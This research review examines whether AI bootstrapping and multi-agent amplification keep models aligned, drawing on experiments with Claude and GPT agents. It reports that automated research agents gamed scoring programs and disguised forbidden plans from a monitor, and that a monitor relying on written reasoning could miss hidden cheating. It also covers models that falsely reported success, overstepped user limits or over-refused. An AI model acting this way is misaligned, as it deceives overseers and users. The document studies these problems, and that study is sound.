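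A successor can also lose abilities by copying an overseer too closely. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026) used a model of 1.5 billion parameters to teach one of 7 billion. Training on problems with checkable answers had raised the smaller model's score on a mathematics competition from 28.5% to 51.3%, but the larger model already scored 56.7%. When the larger model learned to match the smaller one's behaviour, its score fell to about 50%. When it learned only from how the training had changed the smaller model, its score rose to 63.1%.

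To isolate that change, Feng and colleagues compared the probability that the teacher gave to each response before and after its own training:

Δ = log(probability after training) − log(probability before training)

If training raised the probability of a line of reasoning from 10% to 40%, Δ is positive, and the student is rewarded for that reasoning. If the probability was 40% both before and after, Δ is zero, so the student does not pick up tendencies the teacher already had before training. A penalty also keeps the student from moving too far from its starting point.

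Something similar might help in bootstrapping, where a successor may already be better than B at some things. The successor could learn from the differences between B's decisions and A's instead of copying all of B's behaviour. Under the usual assumptions about this kind of training, though, Δ is equivalent to the reward that produced the change from A to B. Feng and colleagues had a reliable reward, because anybody can check the answer to a competition problem. But if amplification made B more flattering than A as well as more capable, the successor would learn both changes.

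## Experiments on systems built from many copies of a model

Researchers can test whether amplification changes an agent's loyalty as well as its ability by running the same model alone and as part of a larger system, then comparing the decisions. Few experiments have done quite this. Most measure whether the larger system gets more answers right, which doesn't always mean it serves the user better.

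### Early tests

The 2018 experiments on toy problems are a clean test of whether B beats A at a task. In one of the five tasks, the model X had to answer questions about a rule that rearranges 64 items, such as where an item ends up after 20 applications of the rule. The hand-written algorithm that stood in for a human split the question in half. It asked X where the item would be after 10 applications, then asked where an item starting from there would be after 10 more. If σ is the rule and x is the item, then

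σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

Christiano and colleagues tracked the accuracy of X and of the amplified system separately by how many splits a question needed. The amplified system was always more accurate than X, which was learning to imitate it. But when questions needed one more split, the amplified system was slightly less accurate on them than X was on the simpler ones, because each of its answers depended on several correct answers from X. Training also took about twice as much computation per question as ordinary training.

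Every question had one right answer, and the algorithm always split questions sensibly. X had no user to flatter or misunderstand. The experiments therefore support the claim that the loop can raise ability without an outside score, but they provide no evidence about loyalty.

*Solving math problems by relay* describes a test by Ought, a research organisation, of whether people can split up harder problems. In the autumn of 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles in relay. Each had ten minutes with the notes and code that earlier players had left. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes per puzzle. The relay players spent 48 hours in total and solved four of the 40 puzzles they started, or one for every 12 hours of work.

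That figure makes the relay look worse than it was, since many puzzles attracted only a few players. Ought also did not run a rigorous comparison with people working alone. But even a chain of 41 players never found a mistake confined to a single line of code. One player recalled opening a ten-page document with no clear next step, and sometimes needed the full ten minutes just to read. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

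In a later trial, Ought (2020) split the job of judging an argument among several people. An expert read a film review by the critic Roger Ebert, made a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false, and supported the claim with smaller claims and quotations. Another expert added quotations against the claim. Each judge saw only one step, and the group accepted the claim only if it accepted every step.

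Judges who saw a claim without any argument did no better than chance. With two layers of argument, the group was right about 69% of the 49 claims. However, Ought chose the cut-off for accepting a step after seeing the results, and two other cut-offs gave 59% and 55%. A single layer gave 65%, and Ought could not tell whether the second layer had helped. The trial therefore showed that evidence helps people judge a claim, but not that a group of judges who each have a limited view does better than a single such judge.

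Some of the errors came from the splitting itself. For example, one false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. In the quotations, Ebert called the activists "kids" and "brats". The whole review made it clear that he meant immature adults, but no short quotation could show this.

OpenAI tried something similar with a language model and a much larger task, training versions of GPT-3 to summarise novels (Wu, Ouyang et al., 2021, *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*). The model could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, far less than a book, so it summarised short passages, then groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. People could rate each summary without reading the book. Without the splitting, each training example would have cost over 50 times as much.

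To test the result, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's on a scale from 1 to 7. Over 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6 and over 15% scored 5. The average was well below that of the human summaries, but B did a job that no single copy of A could do at all. Because the raters had read the books, their scores are closer to a user's considered judgment than anything in the other early tests.

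The summaries of whole books scored lower than the summaries of any of the parts, because mistakes accumulated as the model summarized its own summaries. Some mistakes arose because no copy had enough context. In a passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, somebody asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and summarized it as a marriage proposal. Wu and colleagues also worried that the method could miss major themes that build up through small details, such as slowly growing resentment, because each detail is too minor to include in a chapter's summary.

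### What more computation adds

Current models can read a whole novel at once, so amplification now has to improve on something that a single copy can already do. The simplest method is to run the model many times and keep the best result. Suppose one builder makes 100 attempts and another makes 1,000. The best of all 1,100 attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the probability that it belongs to the second builder is

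1,000 ÷ 1,100 ≈ 0.91

A 91% chance of winning corresponds to a 400-point lead on the Elo scale, so making ten times as many attempts always adds 400 points, as long as the builder can tell which result is best.

*When Agents Slow Down (2026)* compares this with letting an agent work for longer in one session. Four agent systems kept improving on four benchmarks from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, but the gain from each tenfold increase peaked and then shrank. Once that gain drops below 400 points, it makes more sense to start a fresh session and keep the better of the two results.

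Splitting up the work can postpone the point at which starting a second, independent team is better than giving more calls to the first. In *WybeCoder (2026)*, a system for writing verified programs, agents built on GPT-5 divided a goal into subgoals and shared what they learned. Adding calls to one such team was the better choice until the budget reached about 1,200 calls. For agents that worked in sequence, the figure was about 22 calls.

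Teams of models have scored lower on average than single models. *PACE (2026)* pools published comparisons of the two. In 358 comparisons, the single model ran once and always chose the most probable next word. The teams scored about 3 percentage points lower on average and won 37% of the time. Against single models that could make several attempts, teams scored about 5 points lower and won 24% of the time. One research group supplied 180 of the 358 comparisons, and their average deficit shrinks to 1 point if every study has equal weight.

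Much of the apparent advantage of teams in other research may come from extra computation. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning (2026)* gave teams and single agents the same number of thinking tokens for questions that require linking several facts, and the single agents did as well or better. The proposed explanation is that an agent that reports to another can lose information but cannot add any to what it received. Teams should therefore help mainly when a single agent uses a long text poorly or has too few thinking tokens. *PACE* reports consistent results from Tran and Kiela, in which teams led by about 8 points with 100 thinking tokens but trailed by 1 point with 500 and by 2 to 4 points with 1,000 to 10,000.

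The Bootstrapping Lemma does not require B to be efficient, so it is no objection that a team does worse than a single agent given the same amount of computation. A team that uses more computation and still does no better is more of a problem. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent (2026)*, a team with separate planning and executing roles used two to three times as much computation as a single agent, and both scored 0.739.

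The kind of task explains some of the variation. In the studies that *PACE* covers, teams improved results on searches for financial information, which agents can run in parallel, and worsened them on software and planning tasks where each step depends on the last. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems (2025)*, which covers 260 combinations of model, team design and task, similarly reports that coordination lowers performance when it does not suit the task. Larger teams can also become less efficient. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems (2026)*, teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight agents, and more per agent as they grew beyond that.

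Average scores for small teams on standard tests are weak evidence of the best that a large, well-designed system can do. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) note in *Worse Together* that a large number of agents working together produced OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, the subject of one of the Millennium Prize problems. Mathematics suits amplification because a proof can be checked. All of these experiments measure task success, which is all that matters to a user who wants a theorem proved, but a user who wants advice has other interests in the answer too.

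### Teams that drop the user's limits

Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, came closer to a direct test. They ran the same model alone and as an organisation of agents with different jobs, and scored effectiveness and conduct separately. They scored conduct against the principles Anthropic publishes for its Claude models.

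Ten of the twelve tasks asked for a business proposal, and each was modelled on a case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In one task, for example, a regional bank wants to expand and raise its profits. This task was modelled on the case against Countrywide, a mortgage lender that had pursued the same aim through discriminatory lending and settled for $335 million.

Organisations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents wrote proposals that scored higher on business value than a single agent's, but 2.92 points lower on ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. Part of that gap arose because the single agent refused the job more often, but without the refusals it was still 2.27 points. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing which system had written them gave average ethics scores of 0.72 to the single agent and 0.38 to the organisations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

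The transcripts suggest how this happened. Agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, but agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider them. When an agent objected by email, the others sometimes ignored the objection and then left that agent off later emails. The final proposal therefore came mostly from the agents that had not objected.

Whether these organisations served their user worse is debatable. The client asked for profit and got a more profitable plan, and the bank's borrowers would be the first to suffer. B beat A on the client's immediate approval, but it might not on her considered judgment, since she could end up paying a settlement like Countrywide's. The ethics score doesn't directly measure her approval or her judgment.

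The gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on the 0-to-1 scale for the business proposals, but did not shrink for a program that recommends news articles. Shen and colleagues found no general gap for two GPT models, although one of them, GPT-5-mini, had trouble following the instructions for working in an organisation.

The follow-up by Srinivasan and colleagues gives little support to the hope that better-trained models will close the gap everywhere. On the task of deciding which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, the gap for Opus 4.5 had almost vanished in the earlier study. In the follow-up, it was wide again for the later Opus 4.6, and widest of all for the still more capable Mythos Preview.

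The sepsis task forces a choice. Of the 100 test patients, 28 have sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000 and discharging one costs $500. To catch 95% of the cases, a program must treat at least 27 patients, and even if it makes no mistakes the average cost is

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) ÷ 100 = $1,445

The budget is $1,000 per patient, enough to treat at most 14 people. A program that keeps to the budget must therefore miss at least half of the cases. The safety score mostly reflects which goal the agents sacrificed, and only partly how skilful they were.

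Each team had a manager and eight coders, who could not message each other. To find out why the teams' programs missed more cases, Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Single agents scored 24.1 points higher than teams, averaged over five Claude models. Controlling for those three behaviours reduced the difference to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84% of the original difference.

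This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility on that task, but it is not proof, because the researchers observed the three behaviours and did not assign them. The explanation fit a second task much less well. In that task, agents had to build a program that picks 50 news articles to recommend, and the articles that attract the most readers are mostly misinformation. The gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. The same three behaviours accounted for only 16% of it, which was not statistically significant. Agents in the ordinary teams noticed a problem in about 7% of runs, compared with 27% on the sepsis task.

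The table shows how many points each change added to the safety score of an ordinary team, averaged over the five models.

| Change | Sepsis | News articles |
|---|---|---|
| Use a single agent instead | 24.1 | 12.4 |
| Add a group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Make one coder responsible for safety | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Have the manager write down the safety requirements | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Do both of the last two | 31.8 | 8.5 |

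The written requirements seem to have worked by making every coder more cautious, which would explain why they combine well with a responsible coder. They did not lead agents to test more or notice more. Telling all the coders that they were responsible for safety did not close the gap on the sepsis task, and neither did telling them to report any concern to the manager.

The remedies brought B back to A's standard, but there is no sign that they made B better than A. On the sepsis task, the combined remedy appears to make a team safer than a single agent. But a single agent also improves when its instructions remind it that it is responsible for safety, and the repaired teams' results fell within the range of single agents with and without this reminder. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so teams of other models may respond differently.

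Copies that talk to each other may also change each other's views. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) simulated how opinions spread among agents and found that pressure to conform can push a population of individually aligned agents into a persistent misaligned state. In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint et al. (2026) found that interaction can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to group size. A test with nine copies may therefore not predict how ninety would behave.

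### One agent for everybody or one agent each

In the ALBA loop, all the copies work for the same user. Assistants in ordinary use often work for different people who share something, such as a budget or a calendar. Paliskara and colleagues compared a single agent that served everybody with a team in which each person had a separate agent. They used 77 scenarios in four settings:

- Researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs.
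- Programmers have to get their changes into a shared program before a deadline.
- Patients with urgent problems call a clinic that is fully booked.
- Groups of people place a joint food order or book a trip together.

The teams did worse in all four. For the first three, the table shows the percentage of the best possible result that two recent models achieved when a team's agents could message each other.

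| Setting | Opus 5, one agent | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, one agent | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Shared program | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Clinic | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, one member of the group made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did, even when it concerned safety, such as eating early because of a medication schedule.

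The causes varied. With the computing budget, many agents in large teams never did anything. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Some models had the opposite fault: GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so an agent can raise the group's total by taking something from one of its members, and a single score for the group would count that as an improvement.

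In the joint orders, most problems arose because agents acted before reading their messages. A person's request had nearly always been sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had seen it in only 47% to 67% of runs. In more than half of the runs, agents also made at least one claim about a person that their information did not support, according to another model that judged the transcripts. Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgments against human judgments or establish that the unsupported claims led to worse orders.

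Letting agents message each other did not always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 teams succeeded 81% of the time without messaging and 70% of the time with it. Agents without messaging could still read shared notes about each patient.

No single remedy worked everywhere. In teams that shared a computing budget, having a leader rank jobs by value raised scores, and teams of four and eight then outscored the single agent. At the clinic, stricter instructions about booking patients the same day raised Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent. For the joint orders, allowing only a leader to place the order helped barely more than running the same scenario again. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages worked much better. With that block, 73% of the Opus 5 runs that had previously failed succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without changes.

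B should avoid the conflicts of interest in these scenarios, because its copies share a user. Its copies can still leave messages unread or sit idle. And if B assigns one copy to save a client money and another to make her trip comfortable, each may defend its own part of the job as if it had a separate client.

### What a direct test would need

None of these studies cleanly separates a decline in loyalty from a decline in competence. An agent that recommends a bad loan may have misread the terms, or it may have favoured somebody other than the client. To tell these apart, researchers could test the same model, alone and amplified, on many pairs of loans where they know which loan is better for the client over ten years. In half the trials, the worse loan would pay a commission to the company that runs the assistant. The error rate without a commission would measure competence, and any increase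 with a commission would measure disloyalty.

Suppose the results were as follows:

| Agent | Picks the worse loan, no commission | Picks the worse loan, commission |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 30% |
| B | 5% | 20% |

B is much more competent than A but less loyal. It still serves the client better on average, picking the worse loan in 12.5% of trials compared with 30% for A. A study would need to report both average results and loyalty to show that the client is better off with B but that B has a new disloyalty, which could grow if B went on to train a successor.

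The researchers would also have to run a single copy with as much computation as B and the same reminders about its responsibilities. Otherwise they could not tell whether a difference came from the team or from the extra computation and reminders. Some trials should involve choices that the client can judge only later. People who know how each option turned out, and who have not heard B's arguments, should score those choices.

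Detecting small changes in loyalty would take many trials and tokens. Researchers need about 75 trials with a commission and 75 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in errors from 5% to 20%. For a rise from 5% to 6%, they need about 8,000 of each. Running teams of Opus 5 agents once through 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* used 3.4 billion tokens, or about 46 million per scenario. At that rate, 16,000 trials would take more than 700 billion tokens.

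## Experiments in which one model aligns a stronger one

In the ALBA loop, B's judgments teach a successor both how to do its job and what the user wants. In experiments at Anthropic, developers instead make the successor capable in the usual way, with more data and computation, and an earlier model works out how to align it by devising a training method or writing training examples.

To train an assistant that finds flats, B has to be able to tell a good flat from a bad one, but a model that does alignment research doesn't need that ability if it has a reliable test of whether another model is honest. Alignment research relies on this test for much of what the ALBA loop leaves to B's judgment, so a bad test can ruin the result even if the earlier model is aligned.

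### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The first of Anthropic's experiments was the one in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on weak-to-strong training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The student had to learn which of two chat replies people prefer. Its score was the share of the performance gap that it recovered:

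(student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student reaches 75% when trained on the teacher's labels but would reach 80% with correct ones, the student has recovered 0.75 of the gap between 60% and 80%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23. The nine agents recovered 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. One of their methods, which recovered 0.75, ranked the teacher's labels partly by whether similar examples had the same label, then trained the student on the higher-ranked half.

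The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. They could submit predictions to a scoring program as often as they liked, which let them work out a correct label by changing a single answer and checking whether the score rose. On a set of coding problems, they ran the programs that the student was supposed to judge. On mathematics problems, they noticed that the most common answer was often right. The researchers had not predicted any of this, and when they blocked the old tricks, the agents found new ones.

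Wen and colleagues therefore checked whether the methods worked elsewhere. The best one also helped with mathematics and coding, while another helped with mathematics but failed on coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's training system, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. The 0.97 result is good evidence that agents can quickly find ways to raise a given score, but much weaker evidence that they have found a way to align a large model.

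### Ten failures with tests

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment on ten kinds of misbehaviour that existing tests can measure.

| Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a harmful request that somebody has disguised |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
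| Power seeking | Takes harmful or secret steps to gain an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Says something it knows to be false when under pressure |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Games a measure instead of doing what the user wants |
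| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, after four other agents had surveyed the research on it. A copy proposed a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results. If a monitor approved the code, the method trained a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one GPU. A separate program then scored the model, and the copy shared the result with the others. The monitor rejected methods that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model, so the agents could not train the small model to imitate Claude.

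Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour it closed on each of three to five benchmarks. They combined these results with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when results are uneven. A method that closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks scores 43%, whereas an ordinary average would give 63%. A method that makes no progress on one benchmark scores zero.

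The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. The improvements also mostly persisted in audits with Petri, a tool in which one model invents situations that might draw out bad behaviour from another and a judge scores the conversation.

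Using several benchmarks was essential. When a team worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap there, but 2% and minus 12% on two others. The negative result means that training made the model easier to fool on that benchmark. Even with several benchmarks, there were signs of diminishing returns. On Petri's scale for deception, where lower is safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking brought this down to 5.4, and the winning method to 5.7, so the winning method's additional gains on the benchmarks may not have made the model any more honest.

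The small models followed instructions less well after training in all ten cases, and in five their scores fell by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but the test had so few questions that only a drop of more than about 11 to 13 points counted as clear.

Refusing to help is an even easier way to look safe. In a further run, twelve agents spent a week improving a 32-billion-parameter model on ten kinds of behaviour at once. The best version that Chen and colleagues accepted scored 21.6, equivalent to closing about a fifth of the gap on everything. Another version scored 48.0 but refused too many harmless requests, as did 69 of the 73 versions they rejected. Without the check on refusals, the agents would have delivered a model that was less harmful because it helped its user less.

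### The comparison with people, and the cheating

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people to propose methods for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method for each of the seven failures beat the best human idea, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

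The comparison favored the agents, which tried about 150 methods for each failure and kept the best, while people couldn't see results or revise their ideas. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Averages also exaggerate the difference. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and that six people's proposals closed 20% on average, but the agents' best method did only 20% better than the best human proposal.

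Cost is a stronger argument for using the agents. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a person. Chen and colleagues suggest that people build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

After the runs, a monitor read the records of all 1,601 attempts and found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In ten, an agent built training data that copied the format of a benchmark, and in eight, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts involved more than one of these. None of the 39 attempts was included in the reported results.

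The true rate of cheating may be higher, because the monitor was another copy of Opus 4.8 and relied partly on the agents' written reasoning. Agents that plan to cheat currently tend to say so in that reasoning. If a later model learned to leave such plans out, as the model in Google's accidental training run learned to leave out its shortcuts, the monitor would catch less cheating even if the model cheated more.

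### Sonnet 5 and the early Opus 4.8

In all these runs, a strong model fixed much weaker ones, whereas bootstrapping requires a weaker model to align a stronger one. Chen and colleagues therefore gave Claude Sonnet 5 the job of fixing an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 scores 156 on an index of general capability, and the early Opus scores 158. The early Opus had already learned from some examples of good behaviour but had not gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training.

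Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It had to reduce all ten failures together, and it was scored on Petri audits instead of the public benchmarks. Chen and colleagues rejected any attempt that made one of the failures significantly worse, or that made the trained model refuse more harmless requests or become more likely to notice it was being tested.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training sets. The best contained about 2,400 examples that Sonnet 5 had built from simple templates and public datasets. Training on them closed 65% of the gap between the early Opus and a perfect score. The released Opus 4.8, which has had all of Anthropic's alignment training, closes 72%.

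By this measure, Sonnet 5 achieved nine-tenths of what the full training did. Its version still had 35% of the gap to close, compared with 28% for the released model, so if the scale is roughly even, about a quarter more misbehaviour remained. Still, Sonnet 5's version was trained on strikingly little data. One published method of training an open-weight model used roughly 300,000 pairs of answers, about 125 times as many examples. But Anthropic's full training also covers problems that the audit did not measure, such as political bias.

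The 65% is probably somewhat too high, because the winner here was chosen for its Petri score from more than 50 attempts. Some of its lead could come from luck, or from data that suits Petri's way of testing. The experiments on small models avoided this problem because nobody used Petri to choose the winning methods, so it was an independent check. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvement would last through long further training on other tasks, which can change how a model behaves.

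The successor was only two points ahead of the model that aligned it. Most bootstrapping plans call for small steps like this, but one successful step doesn't show that a hundred would succeed. To test whether step size matters, researchers could give the same job to a series of weaker models. If a much weaker model found equally good data, the success would be mostly due to the audit, and developers might be able to take larger steps. If the results got steadily worse, researchers could estimate how large a step is too large.

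Sonnet 5 did not need a deep understanding of what users want, because people had chosen the failures and the audit supplied the score. But it did need to be honest about its work, because an audit can only protect the user from flaws that somebody thought to include. If some of the 2,400 examples had also taught Opus to favour one company's products when a client asked for advice, the audit might have missed it, since none of the ten failures covers this directly. Nothing suggests that Sonnet 5 did this.

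### The plan, and the errors that reviewers miss

Joe Carlsmith and Joshua Clymer both proposed plans in 2025 for handing alignment research over to AI, one generation of agents at a time. These plans are attractive because nobody has to know at the start how to align a superintelligence, and people hand over the lead only when the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the AI Security Institute, argue that this could fail without sabotage. They are concerned about a safety assessment that looks convincing but is wrong. They set aside cases where the agents are scheming, and cases where nobody finds a solution and everybody knows it. The experiments at Anthropic bear on some of the argument's premises more than others.

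The first premise is that the research must produce a trustworthy estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming. Chen and colleagues' agents produced training methods with scores but no such estimate, and a model that closes 65% of the gap on an audit could have almost any probability of scheming. The experiments therefore leave the most important part of the plan untested.

According to the second premise, the estimate depends on judgments that people make badly and cannot easily check. Developers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a disaster just to see what it does, so they have to test it in safer situations and decide how much they can learn from the results. The experiment with a single prompt-injection benchmark shows how misleading such results can be, even for a simple failure. Chen and colleagues discovered the problem because they had other benchmarks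 to compare. They had also decided in advance to check for refusals. People made these difficult judgments, and the agents only had to raise a score.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect people to have more trouble finding errors in AI research than in human research. Training rewards agents for work that reviewers approve of, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people would not. For example, an agent testing a model for scheming might give the test a file name that reveals its purpose to the model. Agents also produce so much work that reviewers may have to rush.

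The evidence on this is mixed. The tricks in Wen and colleagues' experiment surprised everyone involved, and a few of Chen and colleagues' agents tried to mislead a reviewer. There were also far too many methods for people to check by repeating the experiments, so other copies of Claude did most of the checking. But Wen and colleagues found the agents' methods understandable, and verifying them took far less time than inventing them would have. Both groups worked on problems with a score, where errors are relatively easy to notice. Agents seem to behave worse on harder tasks. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time.

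### Ten studies that are really one

Even if every study is correct, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose there is an even chance that a new model is scheming. Ten studies each test it, and each would certainly pass an honest model but would pass a schemer only half the time. The model passes all ten. If the studies are independent, a schemer would manage this with probability

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001

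The probability that the model is scheming therefore drops from 50% to about 0.1%.

Now suppose that all ten studies assume that the model can't tell a test from real use. If there is a 10% chance that this is false, and a schemer would then pass everything, the probability that a schemer passes all ten is

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001 ≈ 0.101

The probability that the model is scheming is then 0.101 ÷ 1.101, or about 9%. This is more than ninety times higher, although no single study contained a mistake. Ten more studies with the same assumption would leave the probability at about 9%.

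Research by copies of one model is especially likely to have this problem. When Chen and colleagues' agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed used the same basic technique. In another run, the researchers started each of five agents with a different human idea, but the variety had disappeared after about 20 attempts. This lack of variety does little harm when researchers use a benchmark to choose the best method, but it would matter a great deal if people counted each agent's conclusion as a separate reason to trust a model.

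Real safety assessments already combine evidence in this way. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive and unknown misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models it covers. It bases this on four weaker claims, each that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". One relies on experience with earlier Anthropic models and another on an assessment of the new ones. A kind of misalignment that Anthropic's tests can't detect would undermine both, so together they provide weaker support than two unrelated claims would.

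Amplification does not obviously help. B could give each study to a different copy of A and ask how likely the new model is to be scheming, but a copy that sees only one study cannot tell which assumptions that study shares with the others. Bowkis and colleagues criticize existing methods of splitting up a judgment, including debate, for the same reason. They suggest testing agents on sets of related events whose outcomes are known, and on finished research projects too recent to be in the agents' training data.

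Their last premise is that alignment researchers may not get a chance to learn from their mistakes. Unlike a physicist with a wrong theory, who can run another experiment, a developer who wrongly trusts a very powerful model may not be able to undo the damage. This premise matters little for today's models, which developers can usually withdraw and retrain, but it becomes more important with each round of bootstrapping.

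### Whether alignment research would keep up

Some critics doubt that companies would carry out the plan even if it could work. AI companies already employ many people who could do alignment research, but assign most of them to making models more capable. Once models can do research as well as people, a company may assign the models in the same way, because its closest competitor will be only a few months behind.

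Alignment research might still be enough even if it is a small share of the work. Suppose that 50 of a company's 1,000 researchers work on alignment, and that AI multiplies everybody's output by 100. Alignment research then speeds up as much as capability research. It could speed up more if capability researchers have to wait for scarce chips to run their experiments. Whether this is enough depends on how quickly alignment gets harder as models improve, which nobody knows.

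The experiments offer some support for this reply, since each attempt to fix a small model took only half an hour on one GPU. But Chen and colleagues warn that harder failures may appear only after an agent has been working for days. Researchers would then need many long runs to tell whether a fix had worked, while capabilities researchers would still get quick feedback. Alignment would keep improving, but it could fall further behind capabilities with each generation.

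### New models in the autumn of 2026

The history of a model family gives some idea of whether alignment carries over from one generation to the next. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and alignment. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the task it had permission for without checking with the user. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations.

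Astra was also the more capable of the two. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that it was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing. These strengths may be connected to its faults. An agent that pushes past obstacles will complete more jobs, but some obstacles are limits the user set. If a client asks for a hotel under $200 and there are none, a persistent assistant might book one for $260 and report that everything went to plan. Someone who counted only completed bookings would rate it above an assistant that kept to the limit.

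Nothing suggests that OpenAI left Astra's alignment to an earlier model, so its failure is not a failure of bootstrapping. It does show that a successor can be more capable and less honest than its predecessor, even when a leading developer is trying to prevent this. Flaws in honesty and in respect for the user's limits are also the kind that would do the most harm if passed down a bootstrapping chain. Tests detected Astra's flaws before release, which is how the plan is supposed to work, but OpenAI still had to investigate the cause of the decline.

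A model that passes its tests is harder to interpret. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed, on behalf of METR, Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and did not think its evidence could confidently rule out misalignment. The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the company's internal version of the report.

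A weak model can be a reasonable place to start, as Worley argued, because it can't do much harm. But bootstrapping needs models strong enough to do alignment research, and the limits that make today's models safe may not last. In a second review, with much more access to Anthropic's data, METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low. However, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research. Developers could soon rely on models for research that determines how the next generation behaves, just as the main reason for considering those models safe stops applying.
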